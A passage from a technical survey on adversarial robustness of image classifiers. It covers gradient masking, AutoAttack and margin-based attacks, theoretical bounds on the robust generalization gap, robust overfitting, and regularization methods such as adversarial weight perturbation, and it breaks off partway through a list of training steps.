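The smoothed network has almost no robustness, yet under PGD-20 it beats adversarial training by more than 23 points, and its clean accuracy is better too. Gradients rounding to zero cannot explain why PGD fails here, because the network's logits are unusually small. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to misleading local directions, which PGD escapes when it takes larger steps or starts from better-chosen points. That fits the odd rise in accuracy from 64.01% under PGD-10 to 74.83% under PGD-20, since the longer attack took steps half as large.

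*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) used a purpose-built training method to show that smoothing can mask gradients even when combined with adversarial training. Any large robustness gain from changing the softmax should raise the same suspicion. For example, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that high temperatures during training give "enormous robustness" against untargeted gradient-based attacks. Masking defeats such attacks, so this result doesn't establish whether the model is robust or its gradients are masked.

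Researchers look for signs that the estimate is misleading, such as accuracy that rises when the attack takes more steps, or a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. These signs are useful, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a popular list of five signs does not catch every case of gradient obfuscation.

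### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because so many published defenses had collapsed under later scrutiny. They blamed evaluations that used PGD alone, with a fixed step size, a cross-entropy objective and settings that someone had to tune for each defense. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, and it combines four attacks that tend to fail on different networks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy takes 100 steps. It begins with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset points. If the loss is no longer rising reliably, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
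- Targeted Auto-PGD uses a loss based on logit differences. It runs separately against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
- The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The loss in the second attack is a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

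$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The DLR is positive only when the network is wrong. For the picture of a cat, it is −0.5 whether the logits are 2, 1 and 0 or 200, 100 and 0. Rescaling the logits therefore can't weaken an attack that uses the DLR the way it weakens one that uses cross-entropy.

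Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. The variety of attacks was necessary because each attack alone overstated robust accuracy on some networks. Relative to the best of the four attacks, the cross-entropy attack overstated it by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70, FAB by up to 59 and targeted Auto-PGD by less than 12.

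AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The original paper on a network by Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered the estimate to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one. Square Attack had already done much better than the gradient-based attacks run before it, which suggested that the estimate was still too high. AutoAttack therefore now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points. The RobustBench leaderboard also excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components and networks that solve an optimization problem for each image, because no standard attack works reliably on them.

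### Should attackers maximize a margin instead?

Cross-entropy has another weakness as an attacker's objective, which would remain even with perfect gradients and unlimited steps. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. This helps the defender, because lowering the bound far enough forces the error down. But the attacker wants to increase the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that.

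Their example works with ten classes. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a cat in two ways:

- The first leaves "cat" with a probability of 0.11 and every other class with about 0.099. The loss is 2.21, and the label is still "cat".
- The second leaves "cat" with 0.49 and "dog" with 0.51. The loss is only 0.71, but the label is wrong.

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can choose a change that raises the loss without causing an error, even when another change within the budget would cause one. The evaluation then records the image as robust. Robey and colleagues propose maximizing the largest difference $z_j - z_y$ between the logit of any wrong class $j$ and that of the correct class $y$. This quantity is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, so an adversarial example exists within the budget exactly when the quantity's true maximum there is positive. Their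 attack, BETA, searches for the best change separately for each wrong class and keeps the most successful, which takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy, although AutoAttack used more steps and more attacks. This supports using margins more than it supports BETA itself, because targeted Auto-PGD, which also uses differences between logits, matched or very slightly outperformed BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps.

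The guarantee applies to the true maximum, though, and gradient steps on a margin loss can get stuck before reaching it, as they can with other losses. When Fu and colleagues switched PGD-20 from cross-entropy to a margin loss, the robust accuracy of their label-smoothed network fell only from 74.83% to 74.10%. Cross-entropy can also help at the start of a search. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used it to initialize an attack that then maximized the DLR, which reduced the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-100 network to 39.00%, compared with 39.59% for the DLR alone. Robust accuracy was 43.01% when they started with the DLR and then maximized cross-entropy.

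The attack that best estimates adversarial loss is therefore a bad choice for estimating adversarial error, and vice versa. AutoAttack stops on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, when the correct class may still have a probability close to one half. For their baseline network, Stutz and colleagues found a mean loss of 0.99 on the images AutoAttack returned and 3.91 on those PGD returned. Error was higher under AutoAttack, at 62.8% compared with 61.0% under PGD. All four values are lower bounds, so the larger one is the better estimate in both cases.

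### What a weak attack does to the gap

The robust generalization gap is a difference between two lower bounds, so it is not a bound of either kind. If an attack misses some adversarial examples, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{share missed in training} - \text{share missed in test}$$

The measured generalization gap is too small when the attack misses more adversarial examples on test images than on training images, and too large in the reverse case, and both errors occur. The table compares PGD with AutoAttack on three of the networks that Stutz and colleagues evaluated. The third network comes from a variant of adversarial training that stops each training attack one step after the predicted label changes.

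| Network | Attack | Robust test error | Robust training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | PGD | 36.6% | 20.5% | 16.1 points |
| | AutoAttack | 45.8% | 28.6% | 17.2 points |
| MART | PGD | 37.1% | 24.8% | 12.3 points |
| | AutoAttack | 42.8% | 32.1% | 10.7 points |
| Shortened training attack | PGD | 64.1% | 25.9% | 38.2 points |
| | AutoAttack | 67.1% | 34.3% | 32.8 points |

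PGD understates the Pang network's gap by about one point and overstates the MART network's by almost two. With 1,000 images in each set, shifts of this size come from about a dozen images. The third network's shift of 5.4 points is harder to dismiss, and it arises because PGD missed 8.4% of the training images but only 3.0% of the test images.

Gradient masking is more dangerous because it can shrink the loss and the gap together. If the gradient is zero everywhere, PGD returns its starting image, and the measured adversarial loss is roughly the clean loss. The baseline network of Stutz and colleagues had a clean test loss of 0.75 and an adversarial loss of 3.91, and its gap was 20 points on clean images and 52 points under AutoAttack. If its gradients had vanished, a PGD evaluation would have produced figures close to the clean ones, although the network would have been no more robust.

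Robey and colleagues trained a network against the one-step fast gradient sign method. By the end of training, it classified 94.22% of test images correctly under that attack but only 75.43% of clean ones. A true worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always allowed. The network's robust test error under the one-step attack was 5.78%, so the generalization gap measured with that attack could not have exceeded 5.78 points, whatever the training error, yet Auto-PGD fooled the network on every test image.

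## Why the gap is larger under attack

A weak attack can distort the measured gap, but it does not explain why the gap is so large. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained one convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network reached about 90% robust accuracy, with similar errors on attacked training and test images. The CIFAR-10 network fitted its attacked training images fully but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, a gap of about 50 points. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so its gap on clean images was at most 13 points. Later methods narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives typical robust accuracies of around 80% in training and 60% in testing.

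Theorists have offered several explanations for the larger gap. Their results bound different quantities, including the robust error, the gap in loss and the difference between two models. Few of these bounds give useful numbers for a real network.

### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues began with artificial data simple enough to analyze exactly. In their Gaussian model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Each image is its class mean plus random noise:

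$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

The mean $\mu$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1. The entries of $z$ are independent standard normals, and $\sigma$ can grow as fast as $d^{1/4}$, which makes any single entry of the input nearly useless for classification.

One simple classifier multiplies each training image by its label, averages the results to get a list of weights $w$, and labels a new image by the sign of the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, one training example is enough for this classifier to reach a clean error of at most 1%.

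Suppose $d$ is 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, every entry of $\mu$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 4.5. With one training example, the noise in each weight is 4.5 times as large as the signal. But in the weighted sum for a new image, the signal adds up to about 3,072, while the noise mostly cancels and has a standard deviation of about 1,150. The sum has the wrong sign on only 0.4% of new images.

An attacker with budget ε shifts every entry against its weight, which lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. The noise doesn't cancel in that total, because large weights of either sign help the attacker. The total is about 11,300, so a budget of 0.25 removes about 2,800 of the 3,072, and the robust error is about 42%. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights and takes this advantage away:

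| | $d$ = 3,072 | $d$ = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise σ | 4.5 | 11.9 |
| Clean error with one example | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust error with one example | 42% | nearly 100% |
| Examples needed for a robust error below 1% | 4 | 12 |

The larger dimension corresponds to a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. In both columns, the one-example classifier easily withstands attacks on the example it was trained on, so its robust training error is zero and its generalization gap equals its robust error.

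A cleverer learning method would not remove the need for more data. For a randomly drawn mean and $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the expected robust error of any method, including any neural network, is at least $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \frac{1}{d})$ whenever

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

A classifier with that error rate does no better than one that gives every image the same label, which is right half the time whatever the attacker does. The ratio $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ is 6.9 for 3,072 dimensions and 32.5 for 150,528. The theorem doesn't specify the constant $c$, so it gives a growth rate rather than a number of images. Averaging succeeds with on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, so the theorem's rate is correct up to the logarithmic factor.

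The proof constructs one attack that works against every method and doesn't require seeing the classifier. Even the best estimate of $\mu$ from $n$ examples leaves some uncertainty. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. The two classes then look identical, given what the training examples reveal.

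Because real images don't follow the Gaussian model, Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theory, but they can't establish that the Gaussian mechanism is the cause.

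Unlabeled data can supply some of the missing examples. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Gaussian model to show that on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabeled points can eliminate the difference between standard and robust error, if a classifier trained on the labeled points first guesses their labels. In practice, methods of this type usually substitute altered copies of the training images for the independent new points that the theorem assumes.

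### Why MNIST is easier

The Gaussian model doesn't explain the small gap on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues therefore analyzed a Bernoulli model, in which every pixel is either −1 or 1. Each class has a prototype image, and each pixel in an image matches its class's prototype with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \tau$. MNIST images resemble this model's data because most of their pixels are almost fully black or white.

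With 3,072 pixels and $\tau = 0.11$, each pixel matches its prototype 61% of the time, and a linear classifier built from one example again has a low clean error, about 0.4%. Changing every pixel by 0.05 raises its error above 50%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in this model too, linear classifiers need far more examples to be robust.

But the problem disappears if the classifier first rounds every value to −1 or 1, whichever is nearer. This nonlinear step undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust classification as well.

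Thresholding also helped on real digits. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned such a layer, so the change did not expand the set of functions it could represent. A similar layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take values throughout the range. An architecture that suits the images can therefore reduce the data needed for robustness, but an advantage on MNIST may not carry over to photographs.

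### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity leads to a bound on the gap itself, for any distribution of images. Give each of the $n$ training images a random sign $s_i$, either +1 or −1, and then search a class of networks for the one whose adversarial losses $\ell_i(\theta)$ line up best with those signs:

$$\mathfrak{R} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\right]$$

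A class that can line up with almost any pattern of signs can also fit accidents of the training sample. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett use a standard theorem to show that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$\bar{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta) - \bar{L}_S(\theta) \le 2B\,\mathfrak{R} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

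where $B$ is the largest possible loss. With 50,000 images, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is only 0.018, so the bound depends almost entirely on $\mathfrak{R}$.

For linear classifiers with two classes, they calculated how much an ℓ∞ attack can add to the complexity of the scores. If the weights have an ℓp norm of at most $W$, then

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}} \le \mathfrak{R}_{\text{attacked}} \le \mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon W \frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

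The extra term comes from the same sum of absolute weights that the attacker exploits in the Gaussian model. Under an ℓ2 limit on the weights, the term grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Under an ℓ1 limit, it does not depend on $d$, because the limit applies directly to that sum.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit, this term is only $0.008W$. If pixel values are typically about 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, the clean complexity is roughly $0.12W$, so the attack raises the bound by less than a tenth. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a gap about four times as large under attack as on clean images. The linear formula correctly predicts that an attack makes generalization harder, but it doesn't explain an increase of that size.

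Experiments in the same paper support the direction of the effect. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at three sizes (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels), and the gap grew with the number of pixels. To keep each image's ℓ2 length the same, they halved the pixel values each time they replaced one pixel with four. This doubled the strength of an attack with the same ε relative to the pixel values each time, which may account for much of the growth. A penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights reduced the gap for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network under PGD, but such a penalty can also narrow the gap by making the training images harder to fit.

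Deep networks are harder to analyze. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* includes a lower bound on their complexity with the same $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ term, but complexity is a property of a whole class of networks, and training may pick a network that generalizes much better than the worst in the class. The paper's upper bound covers only networks with one hidden layer and replaces the adversarial loss with a larger substitute that is easier to compute. Such a bound limits the difference between the substitute's training and test averages. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that this does not limit the robust gap, because the substitute can exceed the adversarial loss by different amounts on the two sets.

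*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) calls the bounds then available "too loose and vacuous in many settings". A bound is vacuous if the quantity could never exceed it anyway, such as a bound of 150 percentage points on a gap in error. If the bounds for two networks are both vacuous, comparing the bounds gives no guarantee about which network has the smaller gap.

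### Algorithmic stability

Rademacher complexity covers every network in a class, including many that no training run would reach, whereas stability analysis examines the training run itself. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compares two runs on datasets that differ in a single example. If the two networks have nearly the same loss on every image, no single example had much influence, and the expected gap must be small.

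In ordinary training, if the loss is smooth and convex in the parameters and the steps are small enough, two runs whose datasets differ in one example can move further apart only on steps that use that example. With $n$ examples, this is one step in $n$ on average, so the distance between the two runs' parameters shrinks as the dataset grows.

An attack adds another source of drift. Even when both runs process the same image, their parameters differ slightly, and the worst perturbation for one network may be quite different from the worst for the other. The two runs can then take noticeably different steps. Xiao and colleagues show that the expected gap in adversarial loss is at most

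$$\left(2GH\varepsilon + \frac{2G^2}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the size of training step $t$, $G$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and $H$ limits how fast the gradient with respect to the parameters changes with the image. The attack contributes the term with ε, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. If $G$ and $H$ were equal, a budget of 8/255 and 50,000 images would make it about 1,570 times as large as the ordinary term.

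The bound also grows with every training step, which is one explanation for robust overfitting. Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a constant step size of 0.01 and found that robust test accuracy fell faster late in training when the attack budget was larger. They also constructed loss functions for which the attack makes the distance between the two runs grow at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, so a tighter proof could not remove the attack term under their assumptions.

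The bound is numerically far too large, however. One pass through 50,000 images, one at a time with steps of 0.01, gives an attack term of about $31GH$. If $G$ and $H$ were both 1, the bound would be about 31, while a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of only 2.30. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, although Xiao and colleagues derive a similar attack term without that assumption. Two networks trained with the same budget and schedule differ in this formula only through $G$ and $H$, worst-case constants that are hard to measure.

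A bound of this kind also doesn't depend on what the images look like, so it can't explain why MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) addresses this by averaging over datasets instead of taking the worst one. Its bounds depend on the data distribution, grow with the attack budget, and cover ordinary training when the budget is zero.

### When more data drives two models apart

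More training data usually narrows the gap between training and test performance, but it does not always narrow the difference between a robust model and a standard one. Chen and colleagues proved this for their "cross generalization gap", the robust model's loss on clean test data minus the standard model's. Their proof again uses Gaussian data, with linear classifiers and a limit on the size of each weight.

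The standard classifier multiplies each pixel by the label, averages the result, and gives the pixel the largest weight allowed, with the same sign as that average. The robust classifier gives the pixel this weight only if the average is larger than ε. Otherwise it gives the pixel no weight, because an attacker could reverse what the pixel indicates.

Suppose the true average of every pixel is 1. If ε is above 1, a small, noisy sample will still produce some averages above ε by chance, so the robust classifier uses those pixels. With more data, the sample averages settle near 1 and the robust classifier ignores every pixel. The standard classifier learns to use every pixel correctly, so the difference between the two classifiers grows with each additional example.

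If ε is below 1, the difference grows at first, then shrinks because the averages eventually settle above ε and the classifiers agree. The difference can keep growing for a long time when ε is close to 1. With a noise level of 2, it grows for at least the first 18 examples at ε = 0.9 and the first 36 at ε = 0.99.

The theorem concerns clean test data, so it does not imply that more data widens the robust generalization gap. It also does not compare two adversarially trained networks.

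### Smoothness in high dimensions

Two papers from 2026 derive bounds from a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. The "law of robustness" links this constant to fitting noisy data. *Does Order Matter* recounts Bubeck and Sellke's proof that, for certain data distributions, a function can smoothly fit $n$ examples with noisy labels in $d$ dimensions only if it has many more than $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. Wu and colleagues later showed that, for general distributions, fitting noisy examples requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order $n^{1/d}$.

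In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues connect this law to the robust gap. Let $v$ be the variance of the noise in the labels, $r$ the clean squared loss on the training set, and $\kappa$ the function's Lipschitz constant. Then

$$\text{robust gap in loss} \ge v - \left(\sqrt{r} + \kappa\varepsilon\right)^2$$

No function can have an expected test loss below $v$, with or without an attack. If the function is smooth, an attack cannot raise its training loss far above $r$. A smooth function that fits its training data more closely than the noise allows must therefore have a robust gap. For example, if $v = 0.04$, $r = 0.01$ and $\kappa\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap is at least 0.0175. If $\kappa\varepsilon$ is 0.1 instead, the lower bound is zero, so it does not guarantee a gap.

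This is a lower bound on the gap, unlike the upper bounds from complexity and stability. It applies to squared loss and is useful only when the labels are noisy. More and colleagues found that the required Lipschitz constant keeps the order $n^{1/d}$ under attack for the whole class of functions, but depends on the size of the perturbation for functions with low loss. They report no experiments, and there is very little to test on images because $n^{1/d}$ is so close to 1. It is 1.0035 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions.

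*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the gap from above using the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the true distribution. This is roughly the smallest average distance images must move to turn one into the other. For each distance $t$, Chu takes the largest rise in loss that moving a training image by up to $t$ can cause, then draws the lowest concave curve that lies on or above these values. If the true distribution is within distance $t$ of the sample, the gap is at most the height of the curve at $t$.

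Chu's formula does not include the network's width or depth. To show the advantage of this, Chu considers GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers of width 12,288, and assumes a billion training samples. The size-dependent factor is about 365 in a traditional bound for clean data and 8.13 in an earlier bound on the complexity that an attack adds, while the corresponding factor in Chu's bound is 0.998.

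These factors leave out constants and weight norms, so none is a bound by itself. The 0.998 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from $n^{-1/d}$, which is nearly 1 for any realistic dataset in so many dimensions. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.9965, and reducing it to one half would take $2^{3072}$ images. Depth still affects Chu's bound indirectly, because for a plain network the bound contains the product of the layers' norms. If each layer can double a distance, the product is 16 for four layers and 64 for six.

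Chu also measured the gap between training and test accuracy for convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, using ten runs per setting. Greater width, or a depth of up to six layers, did not make the gap grow sharply, and in many cases the gap rose with ε along a concave curve, as the theory suggests. Images with 196 pixels produced a larger gap than images with 3,136, the reverse of the result for linear classifiers in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. The two experiments used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are evidence against a general rule that more pixels mean a larger gap. The measurements are good evidence against bounds that grow steeply with network size, but weaker evidence for Chu's own bound, since many other theories would also allow a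 gap that hardly changes with width.

### From the gap to robust error

None of these bounds is tight enough to show which of two real networks has the smaller gap, and even much tighter upper bounds might not show it. If one network's gap is at most 30 points and another's is at most 20, the first could still have a gap of 5 and the second a gap of 15. A loose bound might rank networks correctly if it overstated every gap by a similar amount, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether it does. Attacking 10,000 test images is a far more informative way to compare two trained networks.

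Even a tight bound on the gap must be added to the robust training error to bound the robust test error. The training error used must be exact or a certified upper bound, because PGD may underestimate it.

A bound on the gap is therefore most useful when the robust training error is close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had almost no robust training error, so a bound on its gap would have been nearly a bound on its robust test error.

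## How the two metrics move during training

Robust training error gets close to zero only late in an adversarial training run, if at all. By then, robust test error has usually been rising for many epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The gap and the adversarial test loss grow over the same period, and both can change far more than the test error.

### One run, epoch by epoch

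In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epoch 100 and again at 150.

Before the first drop in the learning rate, the network did about as well on attacked test images as on attacked training images, so the gap was small. Robust test error reached its lowest point at epoch 103, just after the drop. From then on, training error kept falling while test error rose:

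| | Around epoch 103 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training error | about 40% | 16% |
| Robust test error | about 47% | 57% |
| Gap | about 7 points | 41 points |

Over the last 97 epochs, the gap grew by about 34 points. About 24 came from better performance on attacked training images, which does no harm in itself, and about 10 came from worse performance on attacked test images. The growth of the gap therefore greatly overstates the loss of robustness.

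The adversarial test loss exaggerates it too, for a different reason. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports both loss and error for a ResNet-18 trained for 150 epochs under many different settings. One version, trained with a batch size of 64, had an adversarial test loss of 1.44 and a robust test error of 54.4% at its early-stopping point. By the end of training, the loss had grown to 3.62, 2.5 times its earlier value, while the error had risen by 6.7 points to 61.1%.

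Most of the rise in loss comes from images that the network already gets wrong, but Stutz and colleagues found that the loss also rises on test images that the network still classifies correctly. Neither change affects the error.

### Robust overfitting across datasets

Rice and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this pattern. They ran adversarial training well past the point of lowest test error on four datasets and found robust overfitting on all of them. These are their results for ℓ∞ attacks:

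| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet figure is the least precise, because the error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over those epochs. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of starting a new one. Under ℓ2 attacks, the rise ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

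Clean test error can fail to reveal robust overfitting. While the CIFAR-10 network's robust test error rose by 8.2 points, its clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. A team tracking only clean error would have had reason to keep training.

On CIFAR-10, the test error starts to rise just after the learning rate drops suddenly, but Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting with four schedules that change the learning rate more gradually. These schedules made the error curves smoother, but each had a higher minimum test error than the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training started with a lower learning rate, the test error began to rise before any drop.

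A larger network did not prevent robust overfitting either, but it lowered the test error. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a Wide ResNet, meaning the number of filters in each layer. Doubling the usual width factor from 10 to 20 reduced the lowest robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. More parameters and more epochs both let a network fit its training images more closely, but here the added parameters lowered the test error, while training past the lowest point raised it.

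Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of training with one-step attacks in which the network resists only the weak attack used in training. A stronger attack on the training images reveals it, whereas robust overfitting can be detected only on held-out images.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error. Choosing that epoch on the test set would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation. The pre-activation ResNet-18 checkpoint they chose this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best epoch on the test set.

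With a validation set of 1,000 images and an error near 47%, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The set is large enough to detect a rise of eight or nine points, but not to distinguish two epochs that differ by half a point.

In the run by Wu, Xia and Wang, stopping near epoch 103 instead of epoch 200 lowers test error by about 10 points and raises training error by about 24. The gap therefore shrinks by about 34 points, which overstates the improvement in test error. Wu, Xia and Wang also compared early stopping with several other training methods. Early stopping had the smallest gap because its training error was high, but it did not have the lowest test error.

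Early stopping also changes how training methods compare. The TRADES method had a published robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which appeared to improve on ordinary adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its error rose to 50.6%, so the published result had depended on stopping early. They then stopped ordinary adversarial training at its best epoch and got 42.3% with the same architecture and the same type of 20-step attack, so the apparent improvement had come from the choice of epoch. Both best epochs were chosen on the test set, which makes the 43.4% and 42.3% errors slightly too low.

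### Regularization that mostly reduces fit

Other remedies change training itself. Stutz and colleagues applied many of them to the same ResNet-18 and measured training error, test error and loss for each. The table gives errors under AutoAttack and losses under PGD. All columns except the last describe the network at the end of training.

| Change to training | Robust training error | Gap | Robust test error | Adversarial test loss | Robust test error with early stopping |
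|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 52.1 points | 62.8% | 3.91 | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 53.2 points | 61.2% | 2.12 | 54.0% |
| Strong weight decay | 32.8% | 25.3 points | 58.1% | 1.65 | 54.8% |
| Rotation task | 53.3% | 5.7 points | 59.0% | 1.58 | 58.6% |
| Random labels | 36.8% | 18.2 points | 55.0% | 1.55 | 54.8% |
| Weight perturbation | 43.1% | 11.2 points | 54.3% | 1.31 | 53.6% |
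| Extra unlabeled images | 43.2% | 5.7 points | 48.9% | 1.18 | 48.9% |

Each test error comes from 1,000 images, so differences of a point or so mean little.

Weight decay penalizes large parameters. Strong weight decay cut the gap by 26.8 points, of which 22.1 came from higher training error and 4.7 from lower test error. With early stopping, it gave almost the same test error as no change, so it limited the damage from training too long without improving the best epoch.

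When Rice and colleagues increased weight decay far enough, the gap between the training and test curves closed, but the networks settled at a higher robust test error. At the setting they judged best, the final error was 55.2% in the main text (51.4% in an appendix), well above the 46.9% from early stopping.

Cutout, which masks a square patch of each training image, ended at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 49.1%. With early stopping added, neither did significantly better than early stopping alone.

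The rotation task is a clearer case of a small gap caused by poor fit. The network had to predict how far an image had been turned as well as its usual label, and the table shows the result when this extra task had a large weight in the training loss. The gap fell from 52.1 to 5.7 points, but 42.6 of those 46.4 points came from higher training error. The final test error was 3.8 points lower than without the rotation task, but 4.4 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training and early stopping. Extra unlabeled images produced the same gap, with a test error 10.1 points lower than with the rotation task.

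Label smoothing mainly changes the loss and has little effect on error. With smoothing, the gap in loss shrank from 3.74 to 1.65, while the gap in error grew slightly because training error fell more than test error. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) later found a similarly small benefit from smoothing when they added a million generated images to the training set. Smoothing of 0.1 lowered robust test error from 37.2% to 36.7%, and smoothing of 0.4 gave almost no benefit.

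Random labels reduced error much more. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the added randomness may explain this. They drew new random labels for each batch, so the network could not memorize them, and robust training error rose to 36.8%. With early stopping, however, random labels were no better than ordinary training.

Adding noise to the parameter updates can also shrink the gap. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports a gap of about 30 points for standard adversarial training and less than 10 with Gaussian noise added to the gradients. At a small noise level, robust test accuracy was also higher than with standard adversarial training, so the smaller gap did not come only from worse performance on the training images.

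### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation extends the idea of an attack from the image to the parameters. Wu, Xia and Wang train for a low loss even when someone shifts both in the worst direction:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} L(\theta + v,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\|$$

Here $v$ is the shift in the parameters, $\theta_l$ and $v_l$ are the parts of $\theta$ and $v$ that belong to layer $l$, and $\gamma$ limits the shift to a small fraction of each layer's size. The limit must be relative because, in many networks, multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten doesn't change the function the network computes. A fixed limit would treat the original and rescaled networks differently.

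Each training step has four parts:

1. **Attack the images.** PGD-10 finds a damaging change to each image in the batch.
2. **Shift the parameters.** One gradient step moves them in the direction that raises the average loss over the batch, within the limit set by $\gamma$.
3. **Compute the update.** The program calculates the ordinary training gradient at the shifted parameters.
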